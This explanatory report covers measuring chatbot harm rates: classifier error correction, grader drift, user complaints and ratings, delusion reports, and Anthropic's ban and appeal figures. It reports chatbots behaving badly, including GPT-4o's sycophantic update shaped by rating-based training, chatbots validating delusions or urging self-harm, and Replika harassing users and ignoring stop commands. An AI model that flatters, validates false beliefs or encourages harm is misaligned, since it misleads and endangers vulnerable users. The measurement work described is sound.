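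Pinterest uses a continuous version of this method. It samples each item with probability proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score, adding a small constant to the score so that no item has zero probability. It then weights each sampled item by the inverse of that probability to estimate the harm rate. In production, this raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. In a simulation, sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times wider than under proportional sampling, because a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate.

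Reviewers should not see the classifier's verdict before they give their own. In the study of recommenders, the labeling form showed them the verdict. The researchers acknowledge that this pulls human labels toward the classifier's and makes the classifier look more accurate than it is.

### How wide the interval should be

A confidence interval based only on the number of conversations will be far too narrow, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of a prevalence corrected by the Rogan-Gladen formula. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, it is:

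variance ≈ [h(1 − h)/n + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here h is the hit rate among n conversations, θ is the corrected prevalence, se and sp are sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful conversations that people labeled. With a random sample of 10,000 labels in the running example, about 97% of the variance comes from the specificity term. The estimate is 0.10%, with a 95% margin of 0.16 percentage points either side, so the interval includes zero. Running the classifier on ten million conversations instead of one million would hardly narrow the margin.

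The correction works better for common outcomes. Lee and colleagues simulated a language model that judged answers with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Intervals based on the raw judgments almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The corrected intervals were also reliable on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

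The bootstrap, which resamples the data by computer, is an alternative to the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. A language model had correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers drew a new set of papers, drew new error rates consistent with those counts, and applied the correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. They drew whole papers because comments on the same paper are related. A developer should likewise draw whole users rather than single conversations, because conversations from the same user are related.

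Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that doesn't require sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample, and the analyst subtracts the average gap between machine and human labels from the classifier's overall flag rate. Suppose the classifier flags 0.59% of all conversations. If it flags 59 in a sample of 10,000 and people find 10 true cases, the gap is 0.49 percentage points and the estimated harm rate is 0.10%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate in large samples. It also analyzes a tuned version that starts from the human count and weights the machine labels according to how informative they are.

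The table shows results for the running example from Chen and colleagues' formulas and from the standard formulas for hand counts and split samples. Each method uses 10,000 hand labels.

| Method | 95% margin around 0.10% |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±0.16 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.14 points |
| Hand count of a random sample, ignoring the classifier | ±0.06 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±0.06 points |
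| 2,000 flagged and 8,000 unflagged conversations | about ±0.02 points |

For a harm this rare, human labels alone give a better estimate than either simple correction, because 85% of the classifier's flags are false. The classifier is most useful for choosing which conversations people should read. Lee and colleagues likewise found that none of the seven language-model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena improved on an estimate from the same number of human labels alone, although a judge did on an easier benchmark.

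The methods also differ in whether old labels remain usable. If the harm rate in the example halves, precision falls from 15% to 8% even though the classifier is unchanged. A developer who applied the old precision and miss rate to the new hit rate would get 0.093%, nearly the old harm rate, when the true rate is now 0.05%. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid when the true rate changes, as long as sensitivity and specificity do not. Split samples and prediction-powered inference need new labels in each period.

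Sometimes a developer only wants to show that a failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into a maximum hit rate, then lowers that maximum to allow for uncertainty in the classifier's error rates. In the running example, the classifier would flag 0.68% of conversations if the true failure rate were at a limit of 0.2%. If the specificity estimate comes from 10,000 conversations labeled harmless, the hit rate must be below about 0.56% to pass. The observed hit rate of 0.59% fails, although the true failure rate is only half the limit. With 100,000 conversations labeled harmless, the cutoff rises to about 0.64% and the assistant passes.

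In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety, Feng and colleagues kept the risk of passing an unsafe model near the intended 5%. When the judge was good, their test passed more safe models than a test using only human labels, but prediction-powered methods usually did even better. They list rare failures as a limitation because the approximations in their formula may become inaccurate when failures are rare.

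### Failures too rare to find in a sample

Some failures are so rare that even a large audit will probably miss them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer.

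To estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples, the method alters the model's internal activity so that the model produces harmful answers more often, then weights each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This is importance sampling, the same principle behind oversampling high scores. It matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

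The result is a probability for a given request. To turn it into a harm rate for live traffic, a developer would also need to know how often users send each kind of request. Ordinary rewording can change the probability by several orders of magnitude. An automated judge labels which answers are harmful, so its errors carry over into the estimate.

### Comparing two periods

A grader is the classifier or language model that supplies labels for measurement. Before comparing two periods, the developer should freeze the grader by keeping the model version, instructions, threshold and definition of harm the same. In Pinterest's tests on one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 percentage points below that of a single human reviewer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points above. Switching from Claude to Gemini would therefore raise the share of violations found by 18 points, even if the content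 hadn't changed.

If a developer has to change graders, it should run the new one on a stored sample of conversations from the old period. Suppose the old grader flagged 0.59% of conversations in spring and the new one flags 0.69% in autumn. If the new grader also flags 0.69% of the spring sample, the apparent rise came from the grader. Dobi and colleagues keep model versions fixed where possible, retest every update on examples that experts have labeled, and periodically relabel old data.

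A frozen grader's error rates can still change if the responses it grades change. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions from a standard test. One LLM judge was much better at telling right from wrong answers for one model than for the other. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.38 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. In the harder of the two subjects tested, applying one set of error rates to both models gave a confident but wrong ranking of them.

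The same could happen when behavior rules change. Suppose new rules cut the share of bad responses in risky conversations from 10% to 8%, but also make the assistant more sympathetic. The grader sometimes misclassifies sympathy as agreement with a delusion, so its specificity falls from 95% to 90%, while its sensitivity stays at 80%. It flags 12.5% of the old responses and 15.6% of the new ones. Correcting both figures with the old error rates gives 10% and 14.1%, so the better rules look worse. Correcting the second figure with error rates measured on the new responses gives 8%. People therefore need to label responses from each rule set.

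Even recently measured error rates are averages, so they can hide errors that follow a pattern. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that when language models labeled web forum comments, the labels showed an escalation that came from people addressing each other as "you". Correcting for validated error rates did not remove the resulting bias. The researchers did not find this bias in chatbot dialogues, but their advice to check errors separately in different parts of a conversation would suit a developer worried about safeguards weakening over many messages.

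### When human labelers disagree

All these corrections treat the human label as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that labelers agree or settle disagreements by a set procedure. But the clinicians who graded ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed only about three-quarters of the time.

Some disagreement comes from mistakes, which matter a lot when harm is rare. If a reviewer wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless conversations as harmful, a hand count of the running example would include 999 false cases, about as many as the true ones. Having three people label each conversation and taking the majority label removes most of these mistakes. Dobi and colleagues found that a majority of three reviewers scored about 3 points higher than a single reviewer when both were compared with labels settled by experts. The scores were measured in F1, which combines precision and recall.

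A majority vote helps less when reviewers read a conversation correctly but disagree about what counts as harm. Suppose three people label 1,000 flagged conversations. All three see harm in 90, two see it in another 60, and only one sees it in another 80. Precision is 9% if a true case requires agreement by all three, 15% if it requires a majority, and 23% if one vote is enough. The developer should publish all three figures and use the same standard for both rule sets. The disagreement does not affect the conclusion if the new rules look better under every standard. If the result depends on the standard, more labels will not settle it, and the developer needs a clearer definition of harm. Feng and colleagues suggest that future methods treat the true label as unknown, so that the interval would reflect the disagreement.

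### Anthropic's child-safety reports

Anthropic publishes how much child sexual abuse material it reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American nonprofit. The figures show that counts are hard to interpret when the detection method changes.

| Period | Number reported | Detection method described |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 421 pieces of content | Hash matching |
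| January to June 2025 | 613 pieces of content | Hash matching |
| July to December 2025 | 5,005 pieces of content | Hash matching and detection classifiers |
| January to June 2026 | 15,079 reports | Hash matching and detection classifiers |

Hash matching compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with fingerprints of known abuse material, so it cannot recognize new images, while a classifier can. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) described only hash matching of known material. In an earlier document, Anthropic said it was working on tools to detect new material. For the second half of the year, Anthropic (2026) also listed detection classifiers, and the count had risen about eightfold.

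The classifiers may not account for most of that rise. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic attributed 12,614 reports to hash matching and only 2,018 to the classifier for new material. If the classifier's share was similar in late 2025, it accounted for roughly 670 of the 5,005 items, and the rest is still about seven times the earlier count. The published figures do not show whether the share was similar. More users, more uploaded images, a longer list of known fingerprints or the extension of hash matching to more products could each have contributed to the rise.

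The 2026 total can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because Anthropic now counts reports instead of pieces of content, and one report might cover several files. The three categories it lists add up to 14,825, which is 254 fewer than the total.

The rise means that Anthropic found and reported much more material. It does not show that abuse became eight times as common among its users, since the company does not publish how many images are uploaded or checked. It also does not show that Claude's behavior rules failed, because the detection systems look for material that users upload, regardless of Claude's reply. To separate a change in users' behavior from a change in detection, Anthropic would need to publish hash matches per million uploaded images for each period, using the same list of fingerprints throughout.

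## Reading user complaints and in-product feedback

User complaints can reveal kinds of failure that nobody expected, which classifiers miss because they find only the kinds their developers have defined. But people notice and report some harms far more readily than others, so complaints can fall while harm rises. Users also sometimes give high ratings to responses that mislead them.

### Who uses each channel

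| Channel | Who uses it | What the record usually contains |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Users, during or just after a conversation | A rating and the conversation, often without a reason |
| Report button | Users who find a response harmful or offensive | The response and a category picked from a menu |
| Support ticket | Account holders, often about billing or access, and sometimes parents | A description in the person's own words |
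| App review | Users who want to warn or advise other customers | A star rating and a short text, without the conversation |
| Complaint to a regulator | People who want an authority to act | A longer account, usually unverified |
| Support-group register | People who believe a chatbot harmed them, and their relatives | Answers to a form |
| Social media | Users, and people who have never used the assistant | A public post that may mix experience with opinion |

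Outsiders rarely see support tickets. One became public through a lawsuit that Kentucky's attorney general brought against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots. According to The Indian Express' *Character.AI chatbots urged users to self-harm, Kentucky lawsuit alleges*, a user emailed the company's help center in March 2025 to report that a chatbot had become aggressive and told the user to jump off a bridge. The state picked this email to support its case, so it doesn't show how common such tickets are.

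App reviews are a public source of user complaints. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 Google Play reviews of the companion chatbot Replika, written between 2017 and 2023. They kept the 35,105 negative reviews and used a language model to flag complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. They then checked the 1,040 flagged reviews by hand and removed 240 false positives, leaving 800. In 85 of these, users described safety measures that failed, such as the chatbot ignoring a command to stop.

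The 800 complaints make up about 0.5% of the reviews, but this is not the share of users Replika harassed, since most users never write a review. The count is also incomplete. To save money, the researchers dropped reviews longer than 68 tokens (roughly a short paragraph), which may have been the most detailed. They also hand-checked only the reviews the model had picked.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, keeps a database that combines complaints sent directly by consumers with data from other contributors. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, found that the complaints about AI services included some disturbing experiences with chatbots, but also objections to capacity limits and missing customer support. Some people complained about cryptocurrency services that they had confused with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Gizmodo's *‘This Was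 Trauma by Simulation’* describes complaints about ChatGPT, some concerning mental illness, which the outlet obtained through a freedom of information request. The number of complaints in any such release depends on the products and dates that the request names, so the count is hard to interpret without them.

Regulators can also influence what people complain about. SAN's *FTC takes aim at AI bias* reports that the FTC has asked businesses and consumers for their experiences with AI systems that serve hidden ideological aims. If complaints about political bias now increase, this request may be the reason.

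### Which harms lead to complaints

Before a harm becomes a complaint, someone has to notice it, blame the assistant for it, know where to complain and be able to do so. The first two conditions are the recognition step in the chain from conversation to complaint, and the last two are the reporting step.

A refusal meets the first two conditions almost automatically, because the user asked for something and did not get it. Flattery often fails the first, since the user enjoys it. A user may feel grateful when the assistant confirms a false belief, and one who later sees the mistake may blame themselves or another person. Some people can't complain at all, such as users who are in an acute crisis or have died.

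The figures in this example are invented. An assistant wrongly refuses 10,000 requests and confirms 10,000 harmful false beliefs.

| Condition | Wrongful refusal | Confirmed false belief |
|---|---|---|
| The user notices | 100% | 10% |
| The user blames the assistant | 90% | 50% |
| The user knows the channel | 50% | 50% |
| The user complains | 10% | 10% |
| Complaints from 10,000 cases | 450 | 25 |

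The two problems are equally common, but refusals cause 18 times as many complaints. Suppose the developer loosens the rules, which halves the refusals to 5,000 and doubles the confirmed false beliefs to 20,000. Complaints about refusals fall to 225 and complaints about false beliefs rise to 50. The total drops 42%, from 475 to 275, although twice as many people leave with a harmful false belief. A developer who tried to minimize complaints would keep loosening the rules.

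### What users rate highly

*Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's study of disempowerment in Claude conversations, tested whether users dislike the conversations it classified as risky. It used 563,612 conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The thumbs-up rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. This was true for each of the three kinds of distortion and across topics.

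They also looked at conversations with signs that a distortion had actually occurred. Ratings were again above the baseline when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below it when users had acted or judged against their own values. This is likely because the researchers often recognized cases in the second group by the user's regret, which meant the user had already noticed the problem. Low ratings therefore mainly identified problems that users could have described in words.

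A rating covers the whole conversation, so it does not show which reply the user liked or how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Timing may also explain part of the gap between risky and other conversations. Positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and risky conversations became more common over the same period. If every risky conversation had come from June 2025 or later, the right baseline would be about 83% instead of 79.8%. Comparing risky and other conversations within each month would remove this effect.

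The study also found that in months when mental health and psychology made up more of the rated conversations, a larger share of those conversations was risky, with a correlation of 0.92. For software development, the correlation was −0.92. The researchers consider this consistent with users preferring risky conversations but cannot rule out other causes. For example, any two quantities that both rise over 14 months will be strongly correlated.

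### Why the risky share of rated conversations rose

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose most sharply around June 2025 but stayed below 10%. The share with signs of actual reality distortion reached about 1% by August 2025, then fell part of the way back. That peak is about 20 times the rate in ordinary traffic in December 2025, but the researchers warn against comparing the two kinds of data directly because people who rate conversations are self-selected.

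The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it happened over several months, and a change caused by the models alone should have been sudden. The new models may also have attracted different users.

Another possible explanation is a change in who gives feedback and why. As models improve, fewer people have reason to click thumbs-down because an answer didn't work. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations a month, of which 200 are risky and 3,000 are complaints about faulty code. If a better model eliminates 2,000 of those complaints, the risky share rises from 2% to 2.5% (200 of 8,000), even though the number of risky conversations stays the same. This would also help explain why the share of positive ratings rose and why software development made up a shrinking share of the rated conversations. It probably explains less of the rise within personal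 topics, where fewer ratings concern faulty code.

To separate these explanations, a developer could track the share of conversations that receive a rating, by topic and by type of user. It could also show a rating request to a random sample of users. Some would ignore the request, but the ratings would depend less on who feels strongly enough to click unprompted.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

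In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the model failed to follow an existing rule.

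OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

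Before the release, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions across different groups of people. The test tracked ratings, preferences between responses and patterns of use, and users seemed to like the update. The company's automated tests also looked good, but none of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

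The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had decided that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about a day.

The case shows why a developer shouldn't use the same kind of feedback both to train a model and to judge it. Training on thumbs-up ratings makes a model more likely to give responses that earn them, so approval is expected to rise whether or not the responses have improved. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

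User feedback was among the signals OpenAI monitored in the two days after the rollout. OpenAI still believes a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so those ratings are worth investigating. A thumbs-up is weak evidence that a response was safe.

Training on human preferences does not always push a model this way. *Who's in Charge?* tested a preference model, which predicts the responses people would favor, that Anthropic had trained to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 test conversations, kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering replies, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate 32 responses to each. Choosing the responses that the preference model scored highest did not much change the share of disempowering ones, so the preference model neither reproduced the leaning in users' raw ratings nor corrected for it.

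### The Human Line Project's 185 reports

Users who do not recognize a harm will not report it, but people close to them may. The Human Line Project, a support group based in Montreal, collects accounts from both through a form on its website. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) started with the 237 responses that arrived between August 2025 and February 2026, and analyzed the 185 that remained after removing duplicates, empty responses and those with too little detail. The support group's chief executive is a co-author, but researchers at King's College London coded and analyzed the reports independently.

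Pairs of raters with clinical experience found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 of the 185 reports (55%). In 50 of those, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Of all 185 reports, 57% mentioned social isolation, 33% a relationship breakdown, 21% a hospital admission and 17% the loss of a job. Four reports by relatives or others described a death by suicide.

The two kinds of reporter described different parts of what happened.

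| Feature of the report | Users' own accounts (95) | Accounts by relatives and others (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Loss of insight into one's condition | 22% | 60% |
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Chatbot validated the beliefs | 38% | 26% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |

Relatives can report the consequences of a chatbot's replies, but users see the replies themselves. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in a delusional episode may not recognize or report their delusions, and that relatives may report the more severe or conspicuous cases. The form probably also affected what relatives reported. Their version has direct questions about whether the person withdrew from other people and whether they said the AI was conscious or alive, but none about what the chatbot wrote. A developer who wants to know which rule failed therefore needs the user's account or, better,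 the conversation itself.

Children sometimes submit reports themselves. Twelve of the 95 users who wrote about their own experience were under 18, but the study of 1,331 published incidents involving AI and children found no account that came directly from a child.

None of the percentages measures the rate of harm among chatbot users. The 55% describes people who chose to fill in a form about harm, and it would stay the same if chatbots became ten times safer and every kind of report fell equally. ChatGPT appears in 68% of the reports, but this does not show that it is more dangerous than its competitors. That figure would be lower than ChatGPT's share of all chatbot use if its share were 80%, and higher if its share were 50%. The form for relatives also lists ChatGPT, Replika, Character.AI and JanitorAI as options, while anyone reporting about Claude or Gemini has to choose "other" and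 type the name.

The timing of the harms is just as hard to interpret. In the 86 reports that gave a date, most harms began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that this period began with the sycophantic GPT-4o update and a new ChatGPT feature that carried memory across conversations, but also that chatbot use was growing. Another possible reason is that the form opened in August 2025 and would attract people with recent problems. The researchers present their findings as an early warning, not as evidence of prevalence or cause.

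### Harm categories from Reddit posts

A form limits what people can report because someone has to write its questions first. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) started instead from Reddit posts. They collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 forums between January 2025 and June 2026, and a language model identified 575,000 that described harms or serious worries about AI. The model summarized each post, then grouped the summaries into 12 categories and 47 subcategories without using an existing list of harms.

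The method revealed harms that expert-written lists tend to overlook, including several kinds of privacy violation. It also revealed grief among people whose AI companion had been discontinued. This matters to anyone who changes behavior rules, because withdrawing a version that people are attached to can cause distress. Posts can also come from people who do not use an assistant and so would never appear in a product's own feedback. They may worry, for example, that a company has taken their data without permission.

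The 575,000 posts make up about 10% of the total, but that share is not a harm rate, because the researchers chose forums where posts about AI harm were especially common. They also counted fears about the future if the writer was clearly distressed. The study left out comments. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated.

Two researchers tested the filter by checking 50 posts it had accepted and 50 it had rejected. Its precision was 70%, so about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts may not describe an AI harm. Its sensitivity was 97%, because it had missed only one true case in the sample. That figure overstates how thorough the filter is, because rejected posts outnumber accepted ones by about nine to one in the full collection. If one in 50 of those rejected posts is also a missed case, the filter missed about 100,000 posts and its sensitivity is closer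 to 80%. This estimate depends on a single post, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Rowe and colleagues accepted false positives on purpose to avoid losing unusual descriptions of harm, and rely on the later sorting into categories to remove them. This is sensible when the aim is to discover kinds of harm, but it makes the filter a poor tool for counting them.

The choice of forums also affects trends. The researchers selected forums by the share of posts about AI harm in May and June 2026, then followed the same forums back to January 2025. This method tends to favor forums where users took up the subject in spring 2026 over those where users had lost interest by then, so a rise over the 18 months could look steeper than it was.

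### Putting complaints to use

A developer should first code each complaint by type of harm and by direction. A complaint is "too permissive" if the assistant allegedly said something it should not have, and "too strict" if it allegedly refused or held back without good reason. Complaints that do not concern behavior, such as those about billing, need a third code. In the invented example above, coding by direction would have shown that complaints about false beliefs rose from 25 to 50 while the total fell.

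Coders should record the user's claim separately from their own finding, because a user may call a refusal too strict when the assistant applied the rule correctly. Two people should code a sample independently, since short accounts are often ambiguous. In the study of 185 reports, paired raters agreed on whether delusions were present only 71% of the time, and a third person settled their disagreements.

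One person may click thumbs-down, write to support and then complain to a regulator, or several people may complain about the same event, such as a widely shared screenshot. The developer should merge these duplicates into one case but record the number of complaints, because a sudden jump in complaints per case is a sign of publicity. Matching duplicates is harder across organizations. The Human Line Project removed names before sharing its reports, which protects privacy but makes it harder to tell whether a user and a parent have described the same case.

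To track publicity, the developer needs to log news stories, lawsuits, changes to the report button, and requests for complaints, such as the FTC's. It should also record the dates of both the conversation and the complaint. Suppose 90 complaints arrive in May, after a news story, and 60 of them concern conversations from before a rule change in March. A developer that counted only by complaint date would attribute all 90 to the new rules.

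Counting by date of conversation corrects this but introduces another bias, because older conversations have had more time to attract complaints. The developer can reduce that bias by comparing the rule sets using only complaints made within a fixed period after the conversation, such as 30 days. Publicity may still raise the reporting rate for recent conversations, so the comparison also needs a check against labeled samples of traffic.

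Receiving few or no complaints about a type of harm is weak evidence that the harm is rare. In the example above, a confirmed false belief had a 0.25% chance of leading to a complaint. At that rate, 400 such cases would have about a 37% chance of producing no complaints.

Complaints are most useful for finding kinds of failure. A single complaint that includes the conversation can prove that a failure is possible. Reviewers can then define the failure precisely, search for similar conversations, and label samples of flagged and unflagged traffic to estimate how often it occurs. They can also test future versions for it, as OpenAI did when it began adding sycophancy tests to its release process after the GPT-4o update.

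## Reading bans, appeals and wrongful refusals

A company can be too strict by banning a user without good reason or by deploying an assistant that refuses requests the rules allow. Banned users can usually appeal, so wrongful bans leave some record. Users usually can't appeal a refusal, so the developer has to search for wrongful refusals itself.

### From detection to reversal

At OpenAI, an automated system or a user report first flags a possible violation. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), staff may then review the flagged content, and the company may warn the user or restrict or terminate the account, depending on the severity of the violation and the user's record. In its report for 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's violations and sends warnings before repeated misuse leads to termination. A person reviews appeals against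 terminations, and OpenAI reverses its action if an appeal succeeds. Users banned by Anthropic can appeal by logging in with the banned account and filling out a form, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

Appeals can reveal wrongful bans but not missed violations, because nobody appeals a company's failure to ban them. Many successful appeals suggest that a company enforces its policy too strictly, but the number of successful appeals doesn't indicate how many violations it missed. Evidence of missed violations comes from other people's reports, when they lead the company to act on something it had left alone.

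### Anthropic's ban and appeal figures

Anthropic has published totals for four half-years. The last three columns divide one rounded total by another.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
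| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the latest period, bans and appeals both grew about eightfold, but reversals grew 25-fold. If reviewers had still granted 3.3% of appeals, they would have reversed about 13,000 bans instead of 42,000. Anthropic may have banned more people wrongly, or its reviewers may have become more generous.

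A change in the reasons for bans could also explain the rise. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of appeals against bans for an unsupported location succeed, compared with 3% of all other appeals. If location bans grew from 2% of appeals to 45%, the overall success rate would rise from about 3% to about 11%, even though neither kind of ban had become less accurate.

Anthropic does not split its ban totals by rule, so nobody outside the company can check how many bans were for harmful use. For the first half of 2025, it named only violations of its usage policy as grounds for action. In January 2026, it added its terms of service and its supported-region policy, and it kept that wording in July. The published text does not show whether the company had begun to count new kinds of ban or only described the old ones more fully. Either way, the 11.4 million bans are not a count of harmful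 use, since some of these users may only have signed up from an unsupported country.

The timing of appeals can distort the ratios too. From the first period to the second, bans fell by more than a third while appeals hardly changed, so the ratio of appeals to bans rose to 5.1%. Some of the appeals in early 2025 may have concerned bans from late 2024, when Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts. Anthropic could avoid this problem by tracking each period's bans until their appeals are decided.

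A similar calculation is not possible for OpenAI, because its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports but not for bans or appeals.

### How many bans were wrong

The last two columns are error rates only under certain assumptions about the bans that nobody appealed. For the second half of 2025, 0.12% of bans (1,700 people) were wrong if every unappealed ban was right, and 3.3% (about 47,000 people) were wrong if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones. Anthropic has published no test of either assumption.

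The general formula is:

share of bans that were wrong = share appealed × error rate among appealed bans + share not appealed × error rate among unappealed bans

If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, the only unknown is the error rate among unappealed bans. The overall error rate for bans in the first half of 2026 depends heavily on it.

| Unappealed bans that were wrong | All bans that were wrong | Number of wrongful bans |
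|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37% | 42,000 |
| 2% (invented) | 2.3% | 262,000 |
| 10.6%, as among appealed bans | 10.6% | 1.2 million |

The truth probably lies between the first and last rows, because someone who did nothing wrong has more reason to appeal than someone who runs hundreds of spam accounts. But some wrongly banned people will not appeal, especially if they can switch to another assistant, and the threat of a penalty may also discourage them. OpenAI warns that it may act against people who misuse its complaints process, and large social media platforms often take such action. Maynard counted more than 1.65 million suspensions for clearly unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025, nearly all of them on YouTube, in *DSA appeals do they work*.

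Reviewers can also make mistakes. If Anthropic's reviewers granted only half of the appeals that deserved to succeed, 21% of appealed bans would have been mistaken, twice the published success rate for appeals. If a quarter of the reversals were undeserved, only 31,500 of them would have corrected mistaken bans.

Social media offers some evidence that internal review can fail. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Dublin, hears disputes about social media companies' decisions. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reports that the centre sided with users in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions, but about two-thirds of those wins were by default because the platform had not supplied the content. The centre overturned the platform's decision in about half of the cases it examined. Users chose to pursue these disputes, so the results do not show how often platforms err in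 general. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists six social media services that the centre covers and no AI assistants.

The success rate of appeals is also a poor way to compare companies. On Tumblr, a blogging site, Automattic approved 42% of user appeals in the second half of 2025, compared with Anthropic's 3.3%. Tumblr's figure includes appeals over single posts as well as accounts. Even when appeals concern the same kind of decision, a low success rate could mean that the bans were accurate or that reviewers rarely admit mistakes.

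### What successful appeals can prove

Successful appeals can still provide a minimum for the number of wrongful decisions. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by researchers at Meta, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out that every genuine reversal is a mistake the company has admitted. There must therefore be at least as many wrongful decisions as genuine reversals, no matter who chooses to appeal. If few people appeal, this minimum is far below the true number.

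This allows a check against a target. Suppose Anthropic had promised in advance that no more than 0.2% of its bans would be wrong. For 11.4 million bans, that permits 22,800 mistakes. The 42,000 reversals would show that it had missed the target, unless more than 46% of them were made for reasons other than a mistaken ban. If there had been only 10,000 reversals, the check would have been inconclusive, because the company might have made many more mistakes that nobody appealed. Anthropic does not publish a target alongside its ban figures, so outsiders cannot run this check.

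The argument holds only if each reversal concerns a ban within the total and reviewers apply the same standard to the same evidence as the original decision. The first condition is uncertain when appeals carry over from one period to the next. The second may not hold either, because OpenAI says it may consider additional information that a user provides on appeal. A reversal based on new information may be correct even if the original decision was justified by the evidence available at the time.

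### Reviewing bans that nobody appealed

The only way to learn the error rate among unappealed bans is to review some of them. The company should draw a random sample and give it to reviewers who took no part in the original decisions. These reviewers should see the evidence that was available at the time, but not whether the company banned the account. The company also has to mix in some accounts that it investigated and left alone, or reviewers would know that every case was a ban.

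Suppose reviewers examine 2,000 of the roughly 11 million unappealed bans from the first half of 2026 and judge 40 of them wrong. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 2.7%, or between 150,000 and 300,000 wrongful bans. If the reviewers found no mistakes, there could still be up to about 16,500 wrongful bans. The 2,000 reviews would be a small addition to the 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in those six months.

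Anthropic should sample bans separately for each ground, since mistakes about users' locations don't show how well the company detects harmful use. It should also re-review some granted and some rejected appeals to measure how often its reviewers err in each direction. Agarwal and colleagues recommend this for granted appeals, and warn that the automated system, the appeal reviewers and the auditors may all misread a policy in the same way, which a larger sample does not fix. Including some outside reviewers could help.

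### Reports under the Digital Services Act

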